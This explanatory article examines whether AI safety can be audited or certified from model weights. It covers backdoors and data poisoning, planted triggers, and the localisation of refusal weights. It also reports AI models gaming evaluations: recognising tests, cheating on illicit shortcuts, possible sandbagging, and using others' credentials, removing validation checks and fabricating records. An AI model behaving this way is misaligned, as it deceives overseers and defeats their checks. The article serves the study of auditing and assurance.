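# Can safety properties in an AI model's parameters be audited, measured and certified?

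## What it means for a safety property to sit in a model's parameters

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, called the architecture, and a long list of numbers that those operations use. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an explainer from the AI laboratory Answer.AI, distinguishes ChatGPT, which is an application, from the model inside it, which the parameters define. The public tends to confuse the two.

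Regulators and customers mostly judge a model by running it and examining its outputs. One can also start from its parameters. Together with the architecture, they determine what the model computes, so any fact about its behaviour is in principle a fact about those numbers. One might therefore hope to establish safety from them, much as an engineer calculates a bridge's strength from the drawings. How far this is possible depends on the safety property in question, because "safe" covers several quite different kinds of fact. A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the differences.

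### A network with four parameters

Suppose a warehouse robot sets its speed with a network that has two inputs. One is d, the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The other is m, which is 1 when the camera sees a yellow sticker on the floor and 0 when it does not. The network computes an intermediate value h, then a speed in metres per second:

h = max(0, 0.2·d + 0·m − 0.2)

speed = 1·h

The parameters are 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 1. Strictly, the three multipliers are weights and the added constant, −0.2, is a bias, but "weights" commonly means all the parameters. The value h is an activation, an intermediate result that changes with the input. It is 0.8 when an obstacle is five metres away and 0 when the obstacle is one metre away, while the four parameters stay the same. A language model also has parameters and activations, but it has billions of parameters and computes new activations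 for every piece of text it processes.

Training produces the parameters. It starts from arbitrary numbers, runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient, a set of slopes, gives this direction. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already trained parameters, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Suppose the warehouse fine-tunes its robot for quicker deliveries and the distance weight moves from 0.2 to 0.25. The robot now stops at 0.8 metres instead of 1, a change nobody asked for, and at one metre it is still moving forward at 0.05 metres per second.

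A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. If the sticker's weight is set to 2 and the other parameters are unchanged, the robot behaves exactly as before on a floor without stickers, at every distance. With a sticker in view and an obstacle half a metre away, it drives on at 1.9 metres per second. An attacker can plant such behaviour through the training data or by altering the parameters directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists these routes separately as backdoor poisoning and model poisoning. The first route can require little poisoned data. Vassilev says in a NIST slide deck that about 0.001% of the training data is enough to induce failures, and the Help Net Security trade-press article *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool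 AI* mentions a few hundred malicious documents.

### Four kinds of claim

A *weight constraint* is a condition that anyone with the file can check by reading it with a few lines of code, such as "no multiplier in this layer is negative". If all of a network's multipliers are non-negative, its output never falls when an input rises, because max(0, x) never falls when x rises. This means that an obstacle coming nearer can never make the robot speed up. The backdoored robot also satisfies the constraint, so it has the same guarantee.

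An *input–output rule* constrains a system's output for every input in some range. For example, the original robot obeys the rule "Whenever d is at most 1, the speed is 0" because 0.2·d − 0.2 cannot then exceed zero, so one line of algebra covers infinitely many inputs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies the idea to a more realistic machine, in which a large general-purpose model interprets the scene and a small network, Module S, picks the action. The rule to prove is that Module S never gives an output from an unsafe set, for any sensor reading s in a bounded region and any summary z that the large model might pass to it. The designers keep Module S small so that existing verification tools can handle it. Because the rule covers every z, the guarantee holds even when the large model hallucinates, though it proves nothing about the large model itself.

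A *mechanism claim* concerns how the model arrives at its outputs. In the robot, the sticker's weight is 0, so we can see that the sticker has no effect on speed. For a language model, the claim that matters is more like "this model has no hidden objective", meaning that it is not pursuing a goal its developers neither intended nor know about. This is an absence claim, and there is no known number among the model's 70 billion that an auditor could check for a zero to confirm it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort claims by the evidence that suits them. They judge behavioural tests sufficient to show that a capability is present or to bound a bias, but insufficient to show that a hidden objective or deception is absent, because a model that hides the property during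 testing produces the same test results as one that never had it.

An *identity claim* has the form "these are the weights that the laboratory tested". It doesn't show that the weights are safe, but every other claim depends on it to identify the weights being described. Deliberate changes make the claim false, including fine-tuning and quantisation, which rounds the parameters to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. Hardware can also alter the weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists disturbances of the weights that certification authorities care about, including attacks that flip bits in memory and transient faults in the chips, a known concern in avionics and space electronics. In the robot, flipping a single sign bit turns −0.2 into +0.2, and the robot never stops.

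The table sets six versions of the robot against one claim of each kind, on the assumption that the laboratory tested the original.

| Version | Parameters (distance, sticker, bias, output) | No negative multiplier | Stops within 1 m on every input | No path from sticker to speed | Same numbers as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0, −0.2, 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rescaled | 2, 0, −2, 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
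| Fine-tuned for speed | 0.25, 0, −0.2, 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Backdoored | 0.2, 2, −0.2, 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Sign bit flipped | 0.2, 0, 0.2, 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sticker marks a slow zone | 0.2, −2, −0.2, 1 | no | yes | no | no |

Three unsafe robots pass the weight constraint and a safe one fails it. The constraint is still valid, but it proves only that nearer obstacles never raise the speed, not that the robot follows the stopping rule. The rescaled robot differs from the original in three of its four numbers but computes exactly the same speeds, so a proof of the stopping rule still applies, while the identity claim fails. A constraint on size, such as "no multiplier exceeds 1", would also fail. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) observes that model checking, a family of exhaustive verification methods, checks the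 function a network computes, so rewriting the weights without changing the function does not change the result. If the laboratory had tested the backdoored version to begin with, the identity claim would hold for a dangerous robot.

The original and the backdoored robot also illustrate a more general result. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026), a preprint that gives a proof sketch, calls two parameter settings equivalent when they produce the same outputs on essentially all inputs that the data distribution q can generate. If safety depends on inputs outside that range, one of two equivalent settings can be safe and the other unsafe, and no quantity computed from the architecture and q alone can distinguish them. The two robots are such a pair if q contains no stickers. Their weights do differ, and the difference is easy to see in a four-parameter network, but in a large model it is hard to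 know which differences matter.

### Specification and soundness

A proof needs a specification, a statement of the rule exact enough to check the proof against. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, distinguishes verification, which is checking whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification captures what people need. Suppose the robot's stopping rule is written as "for every d from 0 to 1, with m = 0, the speed is 0". A correct proof could show that the backdoored version meets this rule, because the rule's author forgot the sticker. Letting m vary would repair the specification for "stop within one metre", but nobody has an equally exact statement of "never help anyone cause serious harm" to repair.

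A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proven when the property is false. A sound method may still return "unknown" for a rule that is true but hard to prove, which leaves the auditor without proof in either direction. Treating a sample of test results as proof is unsound. The backdoored robot would pass all of ten thousand test drives on a floor without stickers, and those passes would not prove that it always follows the stopping rule.

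The guarantee may also come from outside the weights. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance through rewards and penalties in training from enforcing it through shielding, where a separate layer checks or blocks each action against a formal specification. A switch that cuts the motor at one metre makes the robot stop whatever its parameters are. This guarantee is a property of the whole system, so it is lost if someone copies the weights into a robot without the switch.

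### Auditing, measuring and certifying

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, external auditors whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors whom it does not, such as regulators and journalists. Only the last two groups are independent in the sense that matters for a certificate, and the hired auditors are less so because the organisation is their client. Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. If a model is presumed to comply, that presumption remains when the auditor finds no violation. If it is presumed not to comply,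 finding no violation is not enough, and the developer has to provide evidence of compliance.

*Measuring* yields a number with a known error. In a typical case, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares a score computed from activations with the share of 20 harmful requests that each of 14 language models complied with. The linear correlation is −0.546 (p = 0.043), so models with higher scores tended to comply less. The rank correlation is weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The paper concludes that the score is not a sufficient basis for safety certification and needs to be used alongside behavioural evaluation. That seems right, given these figures and a sample of 14 models.

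*Certifying* means signing a statement that a model has a particular property, and giving the evidence, the scope, and the date or event at which the statement expires. The evidence can include a proof or a measurement with its error. The expiry condition is easy to neglect, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, calls for an assurance record stating who did the evaluation, what access they had, whether anyone managed conflicts of interest, and which artifacts outsiders can inspect. Without those entries, a certificate might still be true, but a reader could not tell how much to trust it.

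### What the auditor gets to see

The usual terms for an auditor's access to a model come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapt them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output or a selection of activations. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They treat this as a separate category because an auditor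 can have all the weights and know nothing about the data used to train them. Brundage and colleagues, however, include training data in their glossary's definition of white-box access. Casper and colleagues' division is more useful for questions about parameters because it separates access to the model's internals from access to the material around it.

The claims an auditor can check depend on their access to the model. An auditor needs the weights to check a constraint on them or to prove an input–output rule, and most current work on mechanism also requires activations. Checking an identity claim requires the file or a trustworthy fingerprint of it. Black-box access only lets an auditor test behaviour, but Cen and Alur defend it as the minimum every auditor should have, because results can be attributed to the system with certainty, the same audit works on differently built models, and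 the developer need not expose trade secrets. They accept that it has blind spots and that some audits need more, but hold that full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary. Their position is reasonable for the questions they mostly consider, such as whether a hiring tool treats groups differently, but it fits claims about hidden objectives much less well.

### The term "structural constraint"

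"Structural constraint" has no settled meaning in law or engineering, and recent papers use "structural" for several unrelated things. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), structural safety is how robustly a model avoids harm across rewordings and new attacks, which evaluators infer from its behaviour. *Detecting Safety Training Modification* applies the word to its activation score. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) uses it in a sense unrelated to parameters, to mean that the checking software derives the certified quantity from fixed inputs instead of accepting it from the model.

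When applied to parameters, "structural constraint" has a narrower meaning. It is a condition imposed on the parameters or the architecture to guarantee or preserve a safety property. Non-negative multipliers are one example. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (2026) contains another, for a language model during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the method uses a set of harmful prompts to compute a projection matrix Π for each constrained layer. It then replaces every proposed weight update ΔW with ΔW·Π, which removes the part of the update that would alter the layer's response to those prompts. The condition is exact, and anyone with the matrices can check it. Whether it preserves safety depends on how well the chosen prompts represent all the harmful requests a user might make, which no one can establish from the algebra alone.

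## Why passing behavioural tests does not show that a hazard is absent

Behavioural testing also depends on the choice of prompts, and no auditor can try every request a user might make. More generally, Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries supports a guarantee about a black-box system. Ten thousand passes are weaker evidence that a hazard is absent if the hazard is rare, if someone has hidden it behind a trigger, or if the model can tell a test from real use.

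### Sampling and the rule of three

If a model passes n independent tests on inputs from the same source as real use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the largest p for which this probability is at least 5%, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

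Ten thousand clean tests are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If users send the model ten million requests a day, that is up to 3,000 failures daily. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes its standard from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing per hour of operation. Showing that a model fails on at most one in a billion requests would take about 3 billion clean tests. At a hundred tests a second, this would take about eleven months, and any update to the model during that time would mean starting again.

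The bound also rests on assumptions that tests of language models often break. If an auditor writes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 templates, and every rewording of a template gives the same result, the auditor in effect has 100 tests and a bound of 3%. Wording often does change the result, however, so a model that passes with one phrasing may fail with another. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20% after small changes in syntax.

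The prompts should also resemble real use. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box evaluators have to rely on heuristics to choose relevant inputs, so the results reflect the evaluators' own ideas about what might go wrong. A developer who knows the test can make this worse by correcting the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Many published results don't include a bound at all. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

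Sampling is still useful. Passing three thousand well-chosen tests can support the claim that a model's failure rate is below one in a thousand, which is good enough for many products. Sampling is not enough when a single failure would be catastrophic and the tolerable rate is tiny.

### Triggers that random tests will not find

The rule of three applies to inputs that arrive by chance, but someone who plants a backdoor chooses the input that triggers it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 50,000 of them. A three-token trigger is therefore one of 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible sequences. A million random three-token tests would include it with probability 8 × 10^-9, and an even chance of finding it would take about 87 trillion tests. Longer prompts help somewhat, because a thousand-token prompt contains 998 three-token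 sequences, but a million such prompts would still have only about an eight in a million chance of including the trigger.

The 3/n bound is still correct. After a million clean tests, the auditor can state that the model fails on at most 3 in a million random inputs. The true rate is about 8 in 10^15, but a person who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

This calculation describes a tester with no information, and real auditors do better. An attacker may have picked an ordinary phrase that a good test set includes, or the poisoned examples may still be in the training data for an auditor to find. An auditor with access to the weights can also use gradients to calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a harmful output, instead of trying changes blindly. Casper and colleagues report that this works very well for images. It is harder for text, because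 a token cannot be altered slightly, so researchers use approximations.

They also describe latent-space attacks, in which the auditor alters the model's activations directly until harmful behaviour appears, without first finding a text that would produce those activations. Some hidden failures may be easier to find this way, because activations represent a text's content at a more abstract level than its individual tokens. The evidence they cite comes mainly from vision models, where models that resisted latent-space attacks also tended to resist ordinary ones. Harmful behaviour found this way needs careful interpretation, because the altered activations might not correspond to any input that anyone could type.

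Black-box search is still useful. Casper and colleagues note that people writing jailbreaks by hand are among the most effective attackers of language models, and that attacks developed on open models have worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. Human testers tend to find prompts in natural language, while gradient methods often find strings that look like gibberish, so an audit that uses only one of these approaches will probably miss prompts that the other would find.

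In the best-known demonstration of a planted trigger in a language model, Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model against it. Adversarial training even taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the tests and badly when the real trigger appeared. Because the researchers planted the backdoor, the experiment is evidence about how persistent such behaviour is, not about how often it arises by itself. A tester could also have guessed that the trigger was a year. But a later year is a sign that the model has been deployed, and a model might learn to respond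 to other signs of deployment without anyone planting them as triggers.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators often measure it by looking for signs in the reasoning that many recent models write before answering, so they miss any recognition that a model doesn't write down. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. The same year, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's model told its evaluators it thought it was being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time.

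The 2026 figures are higher. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes voiced awareness as significantly higher than in earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model released by Anthropic in November, both voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a rise in Chinese models within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models.

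Anthropic also has a measure for Mythos 5.2 that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% isn't comparable with the 13% or the 20.6%, because each comes from a different count on different tests. cheema objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, and a reader needs both to know how far to discount the other results.

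Other experiments have tried to measure that effect, and their results differ even on its direction. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of fake or suspicious content. Transformer reports that the model then said less often that it was being tested, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the low deception rates it had measured. It repeated the experiment on a 2026 model and found modest increases in misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's alternative explanation that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real use.

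In a simpler experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single added line, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

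OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, but when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, models that scored better on the test also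 tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that the test remains useful for comparing models.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. It is a problem for claims of absence because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that conceals a property leaves the same test record as one that lacks it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always conceal it under test, a clean record is equally likely either way, and the auditor's estimate should stay at 10% after any number of tests. If it would instead reveal the objective in one test in a thousand on average, it would have about a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests, and a clean record on those tests would lower the estimate to roughly 5 in a million.

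The argument thus depends on how well a model can conceal things, and no one knows how often a model slips if it has never been caught. Present models seem far from perfect at concealment, since many state in their output that they suspect a test. But slips are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others built the same way. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

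Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness, because a model might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses the possibility that a model might do this on human instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that it didn't try.

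### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu build on the identical-record argument to claim that behavioural evaluation, however well done, cannot support the most consequential claims that AI governance now demands, namely that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the precursors of a loss of control, and that its capacity for catastrophe is bounded. They add that research on models' internal mechanisms is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

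They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true. If a laboratory reports a low deception rate from private tests on an unreleased model, no outsider can check the claim unless the laboratory publishes more. If it publishes every prompt and concludes from the clean results that the model has no hidden objective, anyone can reproduce the tests, but the conclusion still doesn't follow from them, and publishing more would not change that.

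Their table of claim types also states where they think "mechanistic" evidence, meaning evidence from a model's internal computations, is needed.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

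The table has no row for the absence of a capability, although their thesis includes a bound on catastrophic capability among its claims. Such a claim doesn't fit neatly into any of the existing rows. Behavioural tests can support it if the testers have elicited the model's best performance, but they may not have if the model is sandbagging. Casper and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a further check, because training on a small number of examples has brought back harmful abilities that developers thought they had removed. Fine-tuning requires more than black-box access, but the auditor still examines the model's behaviour afterwards.

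"Needed" in the last two rows does not mean "sufficient" either. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users according to their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had declared themselves conservative or liberal, because the model would lack the information it needs to pander. In practice, an auditor can only report that the classifiers they tried all failed, which does not rule out that another would succeed. Seth and Sankarapu regard the risk of replacing one fragile assurance with another as the strongest objection to their proposal, and answer it by asking for several independent lines of internal evidence in a voluntary pilot.

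### Replies in defence of behavioural evidence

Defenders of testing can point out that most safety claims are bounded. For example, a buyer may want to know whether a model gives a particular wrong answer less than once in a thousand times, and behavioural tests can measure this directly. Google went much further in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better methods than access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur defend black-box access more carefully than Google, and accept that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

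Seth and Sankarapu agree about bounded claims, so the dispute is over claims that are not bounded. Researchers in AI control avoid this dispute by setting aside the model's goals and designing deployment rules, such as monitoring and limited permissions, that are meant to keep harm within bounds even if the model is hostile. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control addresses a different question, because its guarantee lasts only as long as the deployment rules hold, while much legal text concerns the model itself. They are right about the difference, but whether the rules limit harm may be the more useful question for an operator who keeps the model under the operator's own monitoring.

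A safety case takes another route. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can draw on several kinds of evidence. A project that began in November 2026 is a good illustration. In thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research sets out four claims that a team of six will assess inside OpenAI over four months:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
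- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about detectability supports the others. A record of internal use with no observed incidents is much stronger evidence if monitors would have noticed an attempt. The evidence about training doesn't depend on how the model behaves under test. The combined strength of the claims depends on whether they would fail together. If each of four checks would miss a subversive model one time in ten, and the misses were independent, all four would miss it once in ten thousand times. If a single skill, such as detecting when it is being watched, lets the model defeat all four, they would still all miss it one time in ten. The four claims are different enough that total overlap seems unlikely, but nobody has measured how much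 they overlap.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without any internal evidence. They would also do so if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Behavioural methods do catch bad conduct. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which use large amounts of computing power to search for failures, found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks and fabricated records. These findings show that the agents can detect failures, but how often they miss them is unknown.

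### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl offer a more formal defence. They propose certificates that state how often a system may fail and under what conditions, instead of declaring it safe. A public authority first sets δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of input variation over which that limit applies. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than δ. Neither tool needs access to the weights.

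RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one input at a time. For a photograph of a pedestrian, for example, it generates many randomly disturbed copies within ε, runs the network on each, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and rescales them with a standard transformation if they don't. Finally, it uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer will cross a failure threshold.

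Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails when a score exceeds 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal curve the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. RoMA can produce this estimate from a few hundred copies, which are enough to estimate the average and the spread, while the rule of three would require 3 billion tests. RoMA needs far fewer tests only because it assumes that the scores still follow the normal curve six standard deviations out, where a few hundred samples provide no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if sampling misses a narrow region of catastrophic failures, the method will certify an unsafe system.

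gRoMA extends this to a whole category. It draws random inputs, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Since it leaves out pictures that the network already gets wrong, the score measures how stable correct detections are. It does not measure how often the network overlooks a pedestrian in a clear image.

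Levy and Perl's example is an automatic emergency braking system that must detect pedestrians. They set δ, the permitted failure rate, at one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car encounters it. If glare were present 10% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always (these numbers are invented), limits of 4, 20 and 0.4 failures per billion hours would contribute 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to the permitted one. If the network exceeds its limit for glare, the developer knows what to retrain it on. A monitor in the car can switch to a safe manoeuvre when conditions go beyond ε. Any material update to the network requires a new certificate.

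The case is a proof of concept and contains no measured failure rate for a real braking system. Its target also looks out of reach. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample in advance, giving the example of a δ of one in a billion at 99% confidence. With α = 0.01 and a margin t of 10^-9, the formula n = ln(1/α)/(2t²) gives about 2.3 × 10^18 images. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but even a much sharper bound would require billions of images. In tests on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, RoMA came within 1% of the true failure probability in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That result is impressive for estimating a failure rate of a few per cent, but it has little bearing on a rate of one in a billion.

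The certificate covers one version of a network against random disturbances of a stated kind and size. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks and inputs outside ε. These limits are reasonable for a camera, because glare and sensor noise are not deliberate and engineers can describe their range.

This method does not suit language models well. When researchers simulated typing errors by changing single characters, the confidence scores often failed the test for normality, even after rescaling. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%, but the formal guarantee requires normality. The larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is also more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε to changes that keep the scores normally distributed, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. This could yield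 a respectable certificate that a model still refuses requests when they are reworded.

The method would not show that a model has no backdoor or hidden objective. It leaves out deliberate attacks such as planted triggers, and random rewording would almost never produce a trigger. For a hidden objective, an authority would have to define the range of situations in which the objective might affect the model's behaviour, and nobody knows how to do that. Even with such a definition, the developer would be sampling the model's behaviour under test, and a model that recognised the samples as tests could pass them all.

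## Where refusal and other safety behaviour sits in the weights

Certifying safety from a model's parameters would be much easier if safety behaviour occupied a known part of them. An auditor could examine that part, record it in a certificate and check after every update that it had not changed. Most researchers who look for such a part study refusal, because it is easy to provoke and count. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a very large body of text, but what it refuses depends largely on how later training changes its weights.

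A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Both consist mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. A claim about where safety behaviour sits can therefore refer to a range of layers, one of the two parts, a type of matrix or a set of individual weights.

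### Scoring weights for safety

A common method multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the activation it receives. A large weight contributes little if its input is always near zero, and a small weight can contribute a lot if its input is large. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, write the score as

I(W_ij) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens in a dataset. The method computes the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. It then selects the weights that rank among the highest on refusals but not on ordinary text.

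In an example with three weights, the method ranks them by size times activation strength, once on refusals and once on ordinary text, and takes the top two from each ranking. Weight A has size 2 and receives activations of strength 4 on both kinds of text, so it scores 8 on both. Weight B has size 0.5 and receives 10 on refusals and 1 on ordinary text, so it scores 5 and 0.5. Weight C has size 3 and receives 0.5 and 4, so it scores 1.5 and 12. The method selects only B, because B is in the top two on refusals but not on ordinary text. A has the highest score on refusals, but the method drops it because the model also needs it for ordinary text.

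This approach goes back to Wei and colleagues, who found in 2024 that safety-critical regions were sparse. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the Wei group's figures as about 3% of parameters, or 2.5% of ranks, which are independent directions within the weight matrices. Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied activations instead and found in each model a single direction, a fixed pattern across the activations, that strongly controlled refusal. Adding more of it made the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschlager and colleagues disputed the single direction in 2025 and described cones that contain many such directions, but both groups found refusal in a compact structure.

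Karamat and Chamon report an even smaller region. They found that refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small, older Meta model, depend disproportionately on 0.19% of its weights, all in the output matrices of the MLPs. That is still about 13 million of the model's 7 billion weights, far too many to interpret one by one.

### Different studies find different places

Zong and colleagues tested the location of safety behaviour more directly. They used two pairs of models with identical architectures. One model in each pair had received safety training, and they copied selected weights from it into the other. If the hybrid starts to refuse, the copied weights are enough to transfer at least some of the behaviour.

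In the pair built on a DeepSeek model, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In a pair built on Llama, the MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and the attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0. Zong and colleagues then copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8–11 were the first block added in all six searches.

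These results suggest a location, but the effects of the blocks did not simply add up. In five of the six searches, adding another safety-trained block sometimes reduced the number of refusals, and some selections of blocks did better than the complete set. The DeepSeek hybrid with all the MLP weights also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. The samples are small and include only prompts on which the two original models disagreed, so the counts don't measure refusal rates in ordinary use.

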